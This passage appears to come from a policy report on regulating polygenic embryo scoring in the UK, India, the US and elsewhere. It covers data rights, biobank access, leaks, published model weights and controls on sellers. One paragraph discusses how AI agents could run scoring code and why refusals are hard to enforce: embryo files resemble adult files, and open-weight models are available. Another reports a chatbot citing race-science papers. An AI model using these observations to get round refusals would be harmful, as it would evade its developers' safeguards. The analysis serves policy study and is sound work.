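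Thompson first responded in The Guardian that there was "nothing to stop" a British couple from seeking the scores or even treatment overseas, but that a licensed clinic should not use the results to decide which embryo to transfer. The government took the same position. In *Genetics*, a written answer to Parliament of 18 December, the health minister Baroness Merron (2025) called PGT-P unlawful for use in the UK and left clinics responsible for selecting embryos lawfully.

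Hickman, an embryologist quoted in BioNews, doubts that the rule would survive a dispute and can't imagine a judge insisting on embryo three when the patient wanted embryo one. That is probably right, since no court would make a woman accept an embryo she had refused. But English courts don't normally order doctors to give a treatment either, and a clinic could argue that transferring embryo one would put its licence at risk. The likely result is that the clinic transfers neither embryo. Few cases would get that far, because the clinic has nothing to dispute if a couple don't mention the scores.

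### Whether patients have a right to the data

In 2026 the HFEA addressed the earlier step, the release of the file. Thompson now argued that embryo data is not the patient's personal data if nobody can lawfully use it for treatment decisions in Britain. Under that argument, patients would have no right to a copy under data protection law, and laboratories could refuse to provide one.

Hickman, by contrast, had claimed that a laboratory would break the law by refusing. The BioNews reply to Thompson gives the legal basis for this view. Article 15 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them, and Article 9 gives genetic data special protection. The reply adds that neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces this law, has given definitive guidance on embryos.

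The HFEA's argument has a weakness, because whether a file contains information about someone doesn't normally depend on what that person may do with it. An embryo's genome also contains a good deal of information about its parents, since every stretch of it comes from one of them. If a parent carries two different letters at some position, there is a 15 in 16 chance that five embryos will have inherited both letters between them. But data protection law covers living people, and an embryo isn't legally a living person. A court could reasonably hold that the file describes the embryo and only incidentally the parents.

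Whether patients have a right to their embryos' data is the most important open question in the British system, because the laboratory is the last place where a licensed clinic or its contractor can stop them from having the embryos scored elsewhere. A laboratory might be able to release the data without allowing selection by sending the files under random codes, so that a couple could have them scored but could not tell which frozen embryo each score belonged to. Patients might argue that the key to the codes is also their data.

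### Enforcement and reform since the leak

No sanction against a British clinic for transferring a scored embryo appears to have become public by late November 2026. The HFEA carried out 11 extra inspections in the year to March 2026 after whistleblowing, complaints or other concerns, but its minutes don't link any of them to embryo scores. It does suspend licences. One clinic received a new three-year licence in January, less than two years after a suspension, according to papers for the regulator's May meeting (HFEA, 2026). The lack of public sanctions over PGT-P could mean that clinics obey the rule or that nobody can tell when they break it.

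The HFEA promised clinics guidance on embryo testing, and its staff took the principles back to the board for decisions in May 2026. A change in the law looks further off. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 11 March 2026* (2026) report that the health department's chief scientific adviser understood the need for reform, but the King's Speech in May, which sets out the government's bills for the session, did not include the HFEA's proposals.

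Hickman wants Parliament to legalise PGT-P for health, with compulsory counselling and no screening for intelligence or cosmetic traits. Hickman argues that the present rule favours patients who can pay an overseas company and leaves them without advice from their own clinic. Hickman runs a clinic that could offer the service, but patients do lose advice under the present rule. The Avenues patients had scores that their clinic could not explain to them.

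Legalisation would bring some of these patients back into the clinic, but a couple with a lawful health report could still send the same raw data file elsewhere for an IQ score. Ishii would consider allowing scores only for serious late-onset diseases with no adequate treatment. Unlike Hickman, Ishii adds the condition that parents should tell the child about the selection, and that the child should be able to learn the scores and receive genetic counselling.

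Much of the British debate is about whether the scores work. The HFEA's scientific advisers concluded in June 2024 that the technology was not advanced enough, and returned to it in the HFEA's *Emerging technologies in embryo and gamete testing* (2026). They object, among other things, that scoring would leave couples with fewer embryos to transfer, because couples would reject some that would have become healthy babies. This objection applies to couples who discard embryos above some level of risk, but couples who only rank their embryos can still use all of them.

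The BioNews reply argues that official caution can ease over time. In October 2019 the HFEA's advisers gave PGT-A a red rating, their worst. In July 2023 they rated it green for reducing miscarriage, and most licensed clinics now offer it. But according to Chain's speech, PGT-A is still rated red for improving the chance of having a baby, which makes the example less encouraging.

### Limits to serious disease in other countries

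Most countries with large IVF sectors restrict embryo testing without mentioning polygenic scores. The table lists the rules behind Ishii's ten-country comparison. Its last column is mostly inference.

| Country | Form of the rule | What clinics may test for | Who oversees it | Polygenic selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Law | Listed purposes | HFEA | Unlawful |
| Germany | Law | Serious genetic illness; faults that lead to stillbirth or miscarriage | Ethics commission | Probably not permitted |
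| Italy | Law | Severe genetic disease | Clinic | Probably not permitted |
| France | Law | Severe, incurable disease; tissue match for a sibling | Clinic, specialist centre and state agency | Probably not permitted |
| Spain | Law | Early-onset, serious, untreatable hereditary disease; faults that affect viability; tissue match | Clinic and national commission | Probably not permitted |
| Australia | Law and national guidelines | Severe genetic conditions; viability; tissue match | Clinic and state bodies | Probably not permitted |
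| Japan | Professional guidelines | Serious hereditary disease; chromosome faults that lead to failed implantation or miscarriage | Professional society and clinic | Probably not permitted |
| China | National guidelines | Single-gene, chromosomal and sex-linked disease; congenital anomalies | Clinic | Probably not permitted |
| Russia | Law and national guidelines | Hereditary disease | None | Perhaps permitted for disease |
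| United States | Professional opinions | No limit | None | Allowed |

In 2019, clinics in the eight countries that ban polygenic selection, or probably do, carried out about 86% of the IVF cycles in this group, while American clinics carried out about 7%. The open market is therefore small compared with the number of patients whose own clinics can't offer polygenic scores.

Germany and Italy once banned all embryo testing to protect embryos. Both relaxed their bans, Germany through an amendment in 2011 and Italy through two Constitutional Court rulings in 2015. Ishii attributes the change to public deliberation and court decisions that gave weight to private and family life. Both countries now allow tests for serious genetic disease, and Italy expressly forbids any other use, which its law calls eugenic selection.

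These rules restrict the raw-data route more than their wording suggests, because they limit how many embryos laboratories test. In Germany an ethics commission considers each case before the test, while in Britain a couple can add PGT-A to an ordinary cycle without the HFEA's approval, and the test also produces a data file. Without a biopsy, a couple has no data to send abroad. But patients who want a chromosome check for ordinary reasons, such as a history of miscarriage, also have to ask permission.

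China's rules date from 2001 and 2003, long before anyone sold polygenic scores. Type 2 diabetes and height fall outside their four categories, so the rules exclude scoring about as clearly as the British Act does. Enforcement is less certain, since Ishii names only the clinic as responsible for oversight. Haining and colleagues mention a reported case in China of embryo selection by polygenic score.

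### India's list of permitted tests

Ishii's comparison leaves out India, which has its own list of permitted uses. Section 4 of the PCPNDT Act allows prenatal diagnostic techniques only to detect chromosomal abnormalities, genetic metabolic diseases, inherited disorders of haemoglobin, sex-linked genetic diseases and congenital anomalies. The board that supervises the Act can add others. The Act's definition of a prenatal test covers the products of conception from fertilisation onwards, which includes IVF embryos.

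Predicted IQ and height are plainly not on this list. Disease scores are less clear, because a seller could argue that type 2 diabetes is a metabolic disease with genetic causes. That argument is harder to make under India's Assisted Reproductive Technology (Regulation) Act of 2021, which permits embryo testing only for known, pre-existing heritable or genetic diseases. A raised chance of diabetes in middle age is hard to describe that way. Together the two Acts probably bar Indian clinics from ordering polygenic scores, although neither mentions them. Nucleus's joint venture in India would have to work within these limits.

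Neither Act forbids telling parents a score that someone else has calculated, and the PCPNDT Act's ban on communication covers only sex. But that ban may unintentionally discourage Indian laboratories from releasing raw embryo data. A complete raw file would reveal the embryo's sex, so a laboratory that released one would risk prosecution for helping a couple select for sex. It could avoid this by deleting the sex chromosome data, which would leave most polygenic scores almost unchanged.

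### Professional guidance in the United States

American clinics are free to ignore ASRM's advice against offering PGT-P. In January 2026 the society concluded that current evidence doesn't support the accuracy or safety of the scores, and that they could mislead patients by overstating what they predict. It said clinics should offer them only in research overseen by an ethics board. According to Ishii, the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology doesn't support clinical use either.

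Companies kept selling after the verdict, and Nucleus released its Vitruvian models eight months later. Only hundreds of prospective parents had used the services by the spring of 2026. Reluctance among most clinics might explain the small number, but so would price and novelty. Refusal by clinics also matters less than it seems, because a clinic that fully follows ASRM's guidance can still order a chromosome check, and a scoring company can work from the resulting data.

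ASRM weakens its position in another opinion, which accepts PGT-M for single-gene conditions that appear only in adulthood. Ishii thinks the same reasoning could justify scores for late-onset polygenic disease. American clinics have also become less cautious about embryo tests in the past. BioNews' *Polygenic Risk, Polygenic Scores, Polygenic Indices* reports a talk by the researcher Dorit Barlevy, who said that clinics at first had reservations about PGT-M and PGT-A but later offered them to more and more patients.

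Professional rules can bind clinics more tightly, as they do in Japan. The Japanese obstetric society also has no statute behind its rules on embryo testing, but it limits PGT-M to diseases that severely impair daily life or threaten life before adulthood and that have no acceptable treatment. Ishii lists the society as an overseer of the testing, whereas ASRM publishes advice and leaves the decision to each clinic.

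### What inspectors can find out

In the British loophole, a licensed clinic does the biopsy and the embryo transfer, and the laboratory records any request for data. The scoring happens abroad, and the parents read the results at home. An inspector could discover that a couple requested their data in March and chose embryo four in May, but no record would show that they chose it because of the data.

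The HFEA could require clinics to record why a patient passed over the embryologist's first choice. Like India's Form F, this record would rely on someone with a reason to hide the truth. It might work less well than Form F, because an Indian doctor who falsifies the form commits an offence, whereas a British embryologist could truthfully record whatever reason the patient gave.

Statistics would not help much either. Suppose a clinic carries out 500 transfers a year, and five of the couples secretly choose by score from five healthy embryos each. The score and the embryologist would pick the same embryo by chance in one case out of five, so the clinic would record about four extra cases of a patient overruling the embryologist. Those cases, under 1% of transfers, would be hard to tell apart from those of couples who had other reasons for their preference.

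Decoys would be easier to use at fertility clinics than in India, where they have to be pregnant. An inspector could call a clinic posing as a prospective patient and ask whether staff would help with scoring or transfer the top-ranked embryo. This would catch clinics that sell the service, as Indian decoys catch doctors who sell sex-determination scans, but it would miss couples who don't mention scoring to a clinic that doesn't ask about it.

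T88 gives clinics a reason not to ask why patients prefer a particular embryo. The patients at Avenues were open about their scores, and Hickman told the regulator. Since then the HFEA has warned that it will act against clinicians who follow a preference based on such scores. The next couple have good reason to keep their scores to themselves, and the staff are safer if they do. South Korean doctors and parents similarly avoided speaking openly about fetal sex by exchanging hints about pink shoes. Those parents needed no expert to interpret the information, but a couple with twenty risk scores for each embryo may badly need one.

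A stricter rule could remove the patient's choice by requiring clinics to transfer healthy embryos in the order the embryologist sets, unless there is a medical reason to depart from it. Most patients would lose little, since they have no other basis for preferring one healthy embryo to another. A determined couple could still refuse embryos until they were offered the one they wanted, but they would have to give up the ones they refused.

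Even the present rules stop British clinics from openly advertising scores, including them in an IVF package or recommending cycles to get a better ranking. Couples who want scores have to know about the raw-data route, pay for a chromosome check and a foreign company's scoring, and interpret the results alone. India's ban seems to have worked mainly on poorer households, who could not pay to get round it, and the British ban probably works the same way. Couples with more money can avoid it entirely by having the whole treatment in the United States.

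## Controls on training data, model weights and software

British clinics are not allowed to calculate polygenic scores, but a couple who have their embryos' raw data can have the calculation done elsewhere. A government that wanted to prevent this could try to control the predictor by limiting who can use its training data, keeping its weights private, or restricting the software that applies the weights to an embryo's DNA.

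### A file of about 200 megabytes

A polygenic predictor is a text file. *The Polygenic Score (PGS) Catalog* describes its contents as a list of variants, the allele to count at each one, and the weight that multiplies the count. Herasight's disease predictors cover about 7.3 million variants each. If every line takes 30 characters, one predictor is roughly 220 megabytes, about the size of a few minutes of high-definition video. Scoring an embryo takes 7.3 million multiplications and about as many additions, which a laptop finishes in under a second.

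The largest language models have tens of thousands of times as many weights as a polygenic predictor, and specialised chips must hold all of them in memory while the model runs. The expense of running these models makes them easier to control. Governments can restrict sales of the chips, and a developer can keep the weights on its own servers, train the model to refuse some requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. None of these measures helps once somebody has the file for a polygenic predictor, because it is a table of weights that runs on any computer and cannot be trained to refuse requests.

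Data is the expensive part of building a predictor. For type 2 diabetes, Herasight had association results from about 250,000 people with the disease and 1.5 million without it. No start-up could recruit that many volunteers, so the companies depend on public biobanks, which can refuse them access. But developers need the data only during development, so tighter biobank rules today would slow the next generation of predictors but leave the current ones in use.

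### What the biobanks allow

UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022) require every applicant's project to be health-related research in the public interest. Universities and companies, British or foreign, apply in the same way, sign the same contract and pay a fee that covers costs.

UK Biobank has decided that embryo scoring can pass this test. Hope Not Hate's *Access to UK Biobank* (2024), an investigation by a British anti-racism group, reports that Heliospect Genomics gained access in June 2023 for embryo screening in the United States. UK Biobank called this "entirely consistent with our access conditions". Heliospect's head, Michael Christensen, also founded PolygenX, a service that predicts embryos' IQ. One of his colleagues told an undercover reporter that UK Biobank was a "godsend" for the field.

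Hope not Hate objects that a British resource supports a service that British clinics can't lawfully provide. It also quotes the volunteers' consent form, which refers to preventing, diagnosing and treating illness and to promoting health. Choosing an embryo for its lower risk of diabetes arguably fits that wording, but choosing one for its predicted IQ fits it poorly. UK Biobank's statement covered embryo screening in general, so it doesn't show whether the approval extended to IQ.

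The contract also requires researchers to try to publish their findings within six months of finishing a project and to return the underlying results for others to use. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, a researcher owns a trained model's weights but must return them to UK Biobank, which can pass them to other researchers. The researcher may also share the model with anyone, unless it could reproduce individual volunteers' records. A table of polygenic weights should normally be shareable, because each weight is a kind of average over hundreds of thousands of people. The rule protects volunteers' privacy but does not limit what a customer does with the model.

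UK Biobank could add a clause to its contracts banning embryo scoring, or banning it only for IQ and height. Adult disease research would lose very little, because doctors could still use the same model weights for adult patients. However, the contracts would bind only the institutions that sign them, not other people who download a published table of weights.

A company could also use other sources. Herasight combined UK Biobank data with results from FinnGen, a Finnish research project, and from the Million Veteran Program in the United States. FinnGen's publication list includes *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, the paper behind Nucleus's Origin models, as work from outside the consortium. A clause would therefore need the agreement of most large biobanks, including those in countries that allow embryo scoring.

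### Misuse of children's data in the United States

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls 28 collections of human genomic data. Applicants must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists, have their institution's approval and explain what they plan to do. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, describes how one group got past these checks.

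In 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, told the NIH that he wanted data to study differences in brain size and cognitive ability between men and women. He was working with people who wanted to compare the intelligence of races, and one of them had called the stated topic "a sneaky way" to get the data. In 2019 they published a paper on ancestry and intelligence, using data from about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. The NIH ordered Pesta to stop and opened an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, it approved his request for a second set of data, from more than 11,000 children in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study.

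In 2021 the NIH suspended Pesta's access for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever issued, and the university dismissed Pesta the following year. Pesta reported destroying the data but wasn't certain whether a collaborator had copied it first. Destroying every copy would not stop the results from circulating. The group has produced at least 16 papers from the children's data. McIntire found that AI chatbots cite some of them in answers about race and intelligence, and that Grok, the chatbot on X, had pointed users to the research more than two dozen times in January 2026.

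The ABCD Study's response, *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, says that the group misled the NIH and that no names or addresses got out. Removing names protects the children's identities, but it does not stop someone from using the data for a purpose the parents never accepted.

McIntire counted at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which the NIH's genomic data was improperly released, used for unapproved purposes or left open to theft. The NIH approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, or about one known incident per 1,460 approvals. The true rate is probably higher. The Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, reported in April 2025 that the NIH lacked the resources to monitor downloads properly and might be missing violations.

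A rule against embryo scoring would also rely on the purpose that applicants state. An applicant could describe an IQ predictor as a study of cognitive ageing, and the biobank might learn the truth only when a product appeared. A company is easier to catch than a private group because it has to advertise its product, but by then it would already have the weights. The usual penalty, loss of access, would only prevent it from using the biobank's data to train another model.

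### UK Biobank's closure in 2026

In April 2026 three listings on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba, offered UK Biobank volunteers' data for sale. UK Biobank (2026) traced the listings to research projects it had approved at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's account. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. UK Biobank banned the investigators and institutions involved.

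UK Biobank says the exported files were tables that included health data, but The Next Web reports that they also contained genetic data. The difference matters for embryo scoring because training a predictor requires each person's genetic variants as well as their health records.

Many older copies are also outside UK Biobank's control. Until mid-2024, approved researchers could download most of the data to their own computers if they promised to delete it when their project ended. The last of those projects finishes in early 2027. The committee that investigated the listings wants UK Biobank to audit the deletions, which the contract allows. Researchers also made some data public by accident when they posted files alongside their computer code. UK Biobank now scans the internet daily for such files and has suspended a major American university over one researcher's carelessness.

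Some claims of leaks are doubtful. Members of the Human Diversity Foundation, a group that promotes racial theories of intelligence, told an undercover reporter from Hope not Hate that they had UK Biobank data. UK Biobank replied in *A message to our participants* (2024) that it had never approved any of them for access, that a search of the internet and dark web had found none of its data, and that they had described a type of file it doesn't use.

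UK Biobank closed its research platform on 23 April and stopped all running analyses. It notified 28,582 researchers, some of whom reported missed thesis deadlines and threats to funded projects. According to the Chinese news outlet Caixin, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote on 22 October that an outside security firm had cleared the platform but that the government and the health service's data controllers still had to approve its reopening. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for researchers there, describes a staged reopening, while UK Biobank was still refusing applications for new projects. The closure delayed adult disease research by at least six months and did not remove any embryo score from the market.

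The reopened platform could nevertheless offer a more precise control. UK Biobank is building an output check, called an airlock, to stop individual records from leaving. Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff, so the final version will be automated. The airlock will let results through, including tables of polygenic weights. UK Biobank could set it to hold back weights for chosen traits, such as cognitive ability, until the researcher agreed to conditions on their use. This would add little cost because the checks will exist anyway. UK Biobank doesn't appear to have proposed this. Ministers could ask for it, since the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) already sets out how government-funded holders of such data should decide who gets access.

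### Public scores and the Origin release

Once researchers publish a predictor, the biobank's rules no longer affect most users. The PGS Catalog is an open database of published scores, each with a file of weights and an evaluation of its accuracy. The University of Michigan also publishes score models as downloadable tables for research on adult disease.

Embryo-scoring companies can use these files like anyone else. Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, examined five reports that Nucleus had issued to adult customers by June 2025. Nine of the disease scores in them appeared to be free models from the PGS Catalog, almost all from studies at least five years old. Herasight found nothing on Nucleus's website to suggest that Nucleus's embryo service used different scores.

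Nucleus Genomics then published the weights of its own Origin models on a site it calls the Genetic Optimization Hub. The models cover nine diseases. According to Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos* (2025), these include endometriosis, arthritis and both main types of diabetes. Nucleus invited other companies to add their weights to the site and announced that further open models would follow. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said that too much of the field had been "shrouded in secrecy".

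If the United States banned embryo scoring, Nucleus could take down Origin's files but could not recover the copies people had already downloaded. Indian officials can seize a portable ultrasound machine, but seizing one copy of Origin would leave all the others. The loss of control is still modest, because Origin covers only diseases and comparable scores were already public.

A government that wanted to stop such releases could get research funders and journals to stop asking researchers to share weights, and get the catalogues to require users to register. These changes would seriously hinder adult medicine. Doctors are studying polygenic scores to identify people at high risk of heart disease and to decide who needs cancer screening. They need the weights to test a score on their own patients, especially patients whose ancestry the original study neglected.

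A ban on weights would also have to cover the published genetic association results used to calculate them, since methods such as LDpred can turn those results into a predictor. Geneticists would lose much of the data they share, in order to stop a use that is still rare.

Catalogues could instead publish scores under a licence that forbids use on embryos. Companies with investors and a reputation to protect would have reason to obey it, but couples working at home could ignore it without anyone finding out.

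### The software that joins the data to the weights

A scoring program has to fill the gaps in an embryo's DNA data, match each variant to a line in the table of weights, check that the file and the table count the same allele, and add up the weights. Free software covers much of this. The open-source embryo-selection repository was written for this purpose, and its developers tested it on OpenSNP, a public collection of volunteers' DNA files. GenomEn, a more general package from 2026, trains and runs predictors, and its licence lets anyone reuse the code. GenomEn's *Risk and Association beyond Linearity* offers ready-trained models for download.

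Pesta's group has already used a public tool to estimate the skin, hair and eye colour of children in the Philadelphia study, which had not recorded these traits. According to McIntire, Pesta uploaded the children's genetic data to a foreign laboratory without the NIH's approval. The laboratory's web tool estimated the traits from 41 variants. The unapproved upload was one reason for the NIH's penalty, which came after the group had its estimates.

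General-purpose AI agents lower the skill this work requires. An agent that writes and runs code can read a scoring package's documentation, convert the files and correct its own errors, so a couple wouldn't need to know how to program. Nobody appears to have published a case of an agent scoring a real embryo from raw data. In the documented British cases, a company in the United States did the work.

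A home calculation can also go wrong without anyone noticing. If a program counts the opposite allele at every variant, it reverses the ranking, so the embryo with the highest predicted risk appears to have the lowest, and the output looks just as plausible. Companies can catch this mistake by testing their software on adults whose health they know, but a couple with five embryos have no such group to test it on.

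An AI company could train its agents to refuse to score embryos, but such requests are hard to recognise. Once a program has filled the gaps in an embryo's DNA data, the file looks like an adult's, and many adults want scores from their own DNA. Five files from the same two parents might come from five embryos or five grown siblings. Refusing all polygenic scoring would block ordinary research, and people could still switch to an open-weight model that runs on their own hardware. UK Biobank's rules on AI address a different danger. They forbid researchers to enter volunteers' records into public generative models, because the records might then reach people UK Biobank hasn't approved.

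Software controls would therefore be the weakest of the three. No agency oversees this kind of code, research on adults uses the same programs, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep them. An embryo's raw file, by contrast, starts in one laboratory, so the HFEA's claim that patients have no automatic right to the file matters more than any restriction on predictors.

### Allowing disease scores but blocking IQ and height

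A narrower policy would permit disease scores and block scores for traits such as IQ and height. Many people would support this distinction, since Furrer and colleagues found far more approval for selecting on health than on behaviour or looks. A regulator could require every seller to report only on health, as Orchid already does by choice. A biobank or catalogue could also withhold weights for the blocked traits.

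The block is hard to define because traits overlap. A seller who may not report predicted IQ could report the risk of low IQ, which puts the embryos in the same order. A score for years of education would put them in a similar order. If it correlated at 0.7 with the IQ score among a couple's embryos, choosing the best of five by the education score would give 70% of the IQ gain from choosing by the IQ score, or 3.4 points instead of 4.9.

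Even disease scores carry some information about IQ. Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic scores and PGT-P lost in translation* notes that the score for schizophrenia is positively associated with the score for time spent in education. Parents who choose the embryo with the lowest risk of schizophrenia may therefore unintentionally choose one with a lower education score. Someone who wanted to select for education could do the reverse and choose an embryo with a higher schizophrenia score, accepting the higher risk of the disease.

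Links that are individually weak add up. For permitted scores that don't correlate with one another, the correlation between the best combination of them and the blocked score is the square root of the sum of their squared correlations:

R = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₖ²)

Suppose a company reports 17 disease scores that are uncorrelated with one another, and each correlates at 0.1 with the blocked IQ score. The best combination would correlate with the IQ score at √(17 × 0.01), or about 0.41. Choosing among five embryos by that combination would gain about 2 IQ points, or 41% of the gain from using the IQ score itself. Real disease scores overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller unless some of them correlated with the IQ score at more than 0.1. The couple would also need to know how to weight the scores, but an analyst could work that out from published data.

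If the laboratory also withheld the raw data, blocking IQ scores while allowing disease scores would thus weaken selection for IQ without ending it. A couple with the raw data could bypass the block, because public data are enough to build a cognitive score, as Herasight has done.

Blocking data at the biobank would harm research more than restricting sellers would. Researchers use cognitive test results to study dementia, and geneticists often try new methods on height because it is easy to measure in almost everyone. Withholding these data from researchers would slow work on adult disease to prevent a sale that a regulator could forbid directly.

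### Checking what the companies claim

The best argument for openness is that it lets outsiders catch false claims. In July 2025 Herasight checked several of its competitors' figures against public information.

Nucleus's ADHD score used only 12 variants, yet the company's customer reports implied that it explained at least 4% of the variation in risk. The best models, with millions of variants, explain about 1%. Herasight rebuilt the 12-variant score, tested it on UK Biobank volunteers and found that it did no better than chance. For nearly all of the diseases Herasight could check, Nucleus's reports implied that the scores were more accurate than they were. Herasight could run these tests only because the weights were public and it had biobank data.

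The other checks relied on the companies' own documents. Genomic Prediction advertised a 38% reduction in the risk of type 2 diabetes from choosing among five embryos, but according to a note on the page, the calculation used unrelated people. Herasight put the reduction for siblings at about 27%. Orchid's published accuracy for type 2 diabetes included the effect of age, which no embryo test can use to tell siblings apart. Taken at face value, that accuracy implied that the score explained about 17% of the variation in risk, while a figure in a footnote implied about 5%. Within three days of Herasight's article, Orchid added an accuracy figure without age for its Alzheimer's score, though it defended its original method.

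Herasight had a commercial reason to look for these faults, and it has kept the details of its own IQ predictor private. Its findings still show that secrecy would protect the weakest products. If a government made all weights confidential, parents would have only the sellers' claims to rely on.

An audit could provide much of the benefit of publishing a predictor's weights. A company would submit the weights to a biobank's secure platform, and independent analysts would test them on pairs of siblings and publish the accuracy. The analysts would need siblings whose data the company had not used in training, because testing on training data overstates accuracy. The weights would stay private, so the audit would not give couples another free predictor.

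American companies have little reason to volunteer for such a test. Daphne Martschenko and Sam Trejo point out in Live Science that little compels them to disclose the studies behind their products, and that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a company may use it to choose embryos. An audit would need a regulator with the power to demand the weights and stop sales of a score that failed.

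## Controls on sellers, advertising and online services

Only an authority with power over the companies that sell embryo scores could force them to undergo such an audit. Sellers are easier to find than copied model weights or people who calculate scores at home, because a business has to make itself known to customers. India's law on sex determination takes advantage of this by banning advertisements as well as tests. The country's Supreme Court spent years trying to apply that ban to search engines, and the case is the closest precedent for restricting software that leads people to a forbidden service.

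### India's case against the search engines

Breaking the advertising ban in Section 22 of the PCPNDT Act carries the same maximum penalty as a first offence of revealing the sex of a fetus. Advertisements under the Act include websites, labels, wall paintings and messages made with light or smoke. If a company commits the offence, its managers are also liable unless they can show that they didn't know about it or had taken proper care to prevent it.

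In 2008 Sabu Mathew George, a public health doctor, asked the Supreme Court of India to enforce this section against Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, alleging that their search engines carried such advertisements. The court's final judgment, *Dr. Sabu Mathew George versus Union of India and others* (2017), reproduces the orders that followed.

In September 2016 the government's lawyer told the court that the companies would introduce an "auto block", which would show a warning and no results to anyone who searched for a forbidden phrase. The proposed list had 42 phrases, most of them combinations such as "gender selection kits" and "prenatal sex determination clinics". It also included "prenatal diagnostic", which describes tests that the Act permits, so a woman looking for information about a test for an inherited blood disorder could have been blocked too.

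The companies said they could block other material only after someone pointed it out. The judges rejected this and told them to develop their own procedures. In November 2016 the court ordered the government to set up a "nodal agency" to take complaints from the public, and gave the search engines 36 hours to delete anything the agency reported. In February 2017 it told each company to appoint an in-house expert body, which would remove offending material without waiting for a complaint and consult the agency in doubtful cases.

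Google objected that the rule would cover general information. In an affidavit quoted in the Supreme Court of India's February 2017 order in *Sabu Mathew George versus Union of India & Ors*, the company pointed out that anyone can read about bombs and murder although both are illegal. It argued that blocking information about sex selection would violate the constitutional right to free expression, which includes a right to know. The government's lawyer replied that this contradicted section 22, and Google's lawyer promised a clarification. The government read the section as covering any message that leads to sex determination, paid or not. On that reading, a newspaper article that named an illegal clinic might break the law.

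The judges took a narrower approach in April 2017. George's lawyer had complained that a search for "Medical Tourism In India" led to a page about determining sex. The judges held that people may search for such a phrase as long as the content doesn't defeat section 22, and said their ruling should not be read as limiting the right to information. The companies agreed not to sponsor advertisements for sex selection and to block items that officials reported. WILMap's *Sabu Mathew George vs. Union of India*, a case note from Stanford, warns that automatic blocking could also remove legitimate information.

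George's side argued that the companies could do far more than they admitted, citing Google's own figures. Google rejected more than 428 million advertisements in 2014, including over seven million from pharmacies without proper accreditation. Its automated systems caught most of them before anyone complained. Google's lawyer answered that some of this material was irrelevant because it did not relate to paid advertisements, and the judges left the point open. The figures do concern advertisers, though, and Google can check and close an advertiser's account but does not control the pages that ordinary search results lead to.

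### What the search-engine orders achieved

The final judgment, in December 2017, didn't settle whether the orders were working. George's lawyer said offending material was still online and the nodal agency had been ineffective. The government's lawyer said the agency passed complaints on and the companies removed the content. The judges told those involved to meet within six weeks and closed the case, leaving George free to file a new petition. The meeting took place on 24 January 2018, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Pre-natal Sex Determination* (2018), an answer to parliament. The answer describes the committees involved but gives no count of complaints or removals.

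Nobody appears to have measured whether the blocking kept couples from finding a provider. India's sex ratio at birth has improved since 2016–18, but the government also ran its campaign for girls and tightened enforcement in those years. Removing advertisements can also deprive officials of leads. The inquiry that led from Bagalkot to an alleged testing site in Maharashtra in 2026 began with a video on Facebook, which the court's orders didn't name.

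None of the orders in the case applies the rule to AI assistants. They bind three search companies and predate the chatbots that many people now use for the same questions. Google and Microsoft have since launched assistants, and the government could argue that the February 2017 order covers those assistants because it requires the companies to delete any offending words that can appear on the internet. The developers of other assistants were not parties to the case, so the government would need a new order to bind them.

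The list of phrases would work poorly on an AI assistant, because a user can ask for the same thing in other words or another language. An assistant might do better than a list, since it can often tell a student asking about the Act from a couple looking for a clinic. Section 22 covers only advertising, so if an assistant worked out sex from an embryo's raw data, the relevant rule would be the ban on communicating sex in section 5. It is unclear whom officials would prosecute.

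### American rules on laboratories and devices

In the United States, the rules that might apply to embryo scores depend on whether a company handles cells, interprets data or advertises.

A laboratory that tests patients' samples needs a federal CLIA certificate, which covers the quality of its work but doesn't show that a polygenic score predicts anything. New York also requires its own permit, including for laboratories elsewhere that take samples from the state. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Permit* (2026) authorises Igenomix, a laboratory in Torrance, California, to carry out genetic testing "limited to PGD", an older name for embryo testing. The permit lasts a year and becomes void if the laboratory changes its director, owner or address.

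One large state can therefore influence laboratories across the country. When Geneoscopy (2024), which makes a colorectal cancer screening test, announced its New York permit, it said it could now serve all fifty states.

A scoring company can avoid most of this by never handling cells. Femtech Insider reported that Nucleus's embryo service began this way, with parents uploading data from Genomic Prediction's tests. An inspector at Genomic Prediction could have checked how accurately the laboratory read the DNA, but not what Nucleus later told the parents.

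The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has objected to similar products for adults. RAPS's *FDA Warns Three Companies Over DTC Genetic Tests* lists letters to three firms that sold tests directly to consumers. One firm, Interleukin Genetics, offered to identify people predisposed to diabetes and heart attack, which is close to what embryo companies promise. In April 2019 the agency warned a Virginia laboratory over tests marketed as predicting how patients would respond to medicines, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetic tests by Inova draw warning letter from FDA* (2019).

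The FDA's position has weakened since then. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down its rule treating tests developed within a single laboratory as medical devices. That ruling was about laboratories, so the agency could still argue that software that calculates disease risks from an uploaded file is a device. The argument would be harder to make for height or IQ, because a seller could say that predicting them is not a diagnosis. Device law might then restrict disease scores, which the public broadly accepts, and leave the more controversial trait scores unrestricted.

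### The "best baby" campaign

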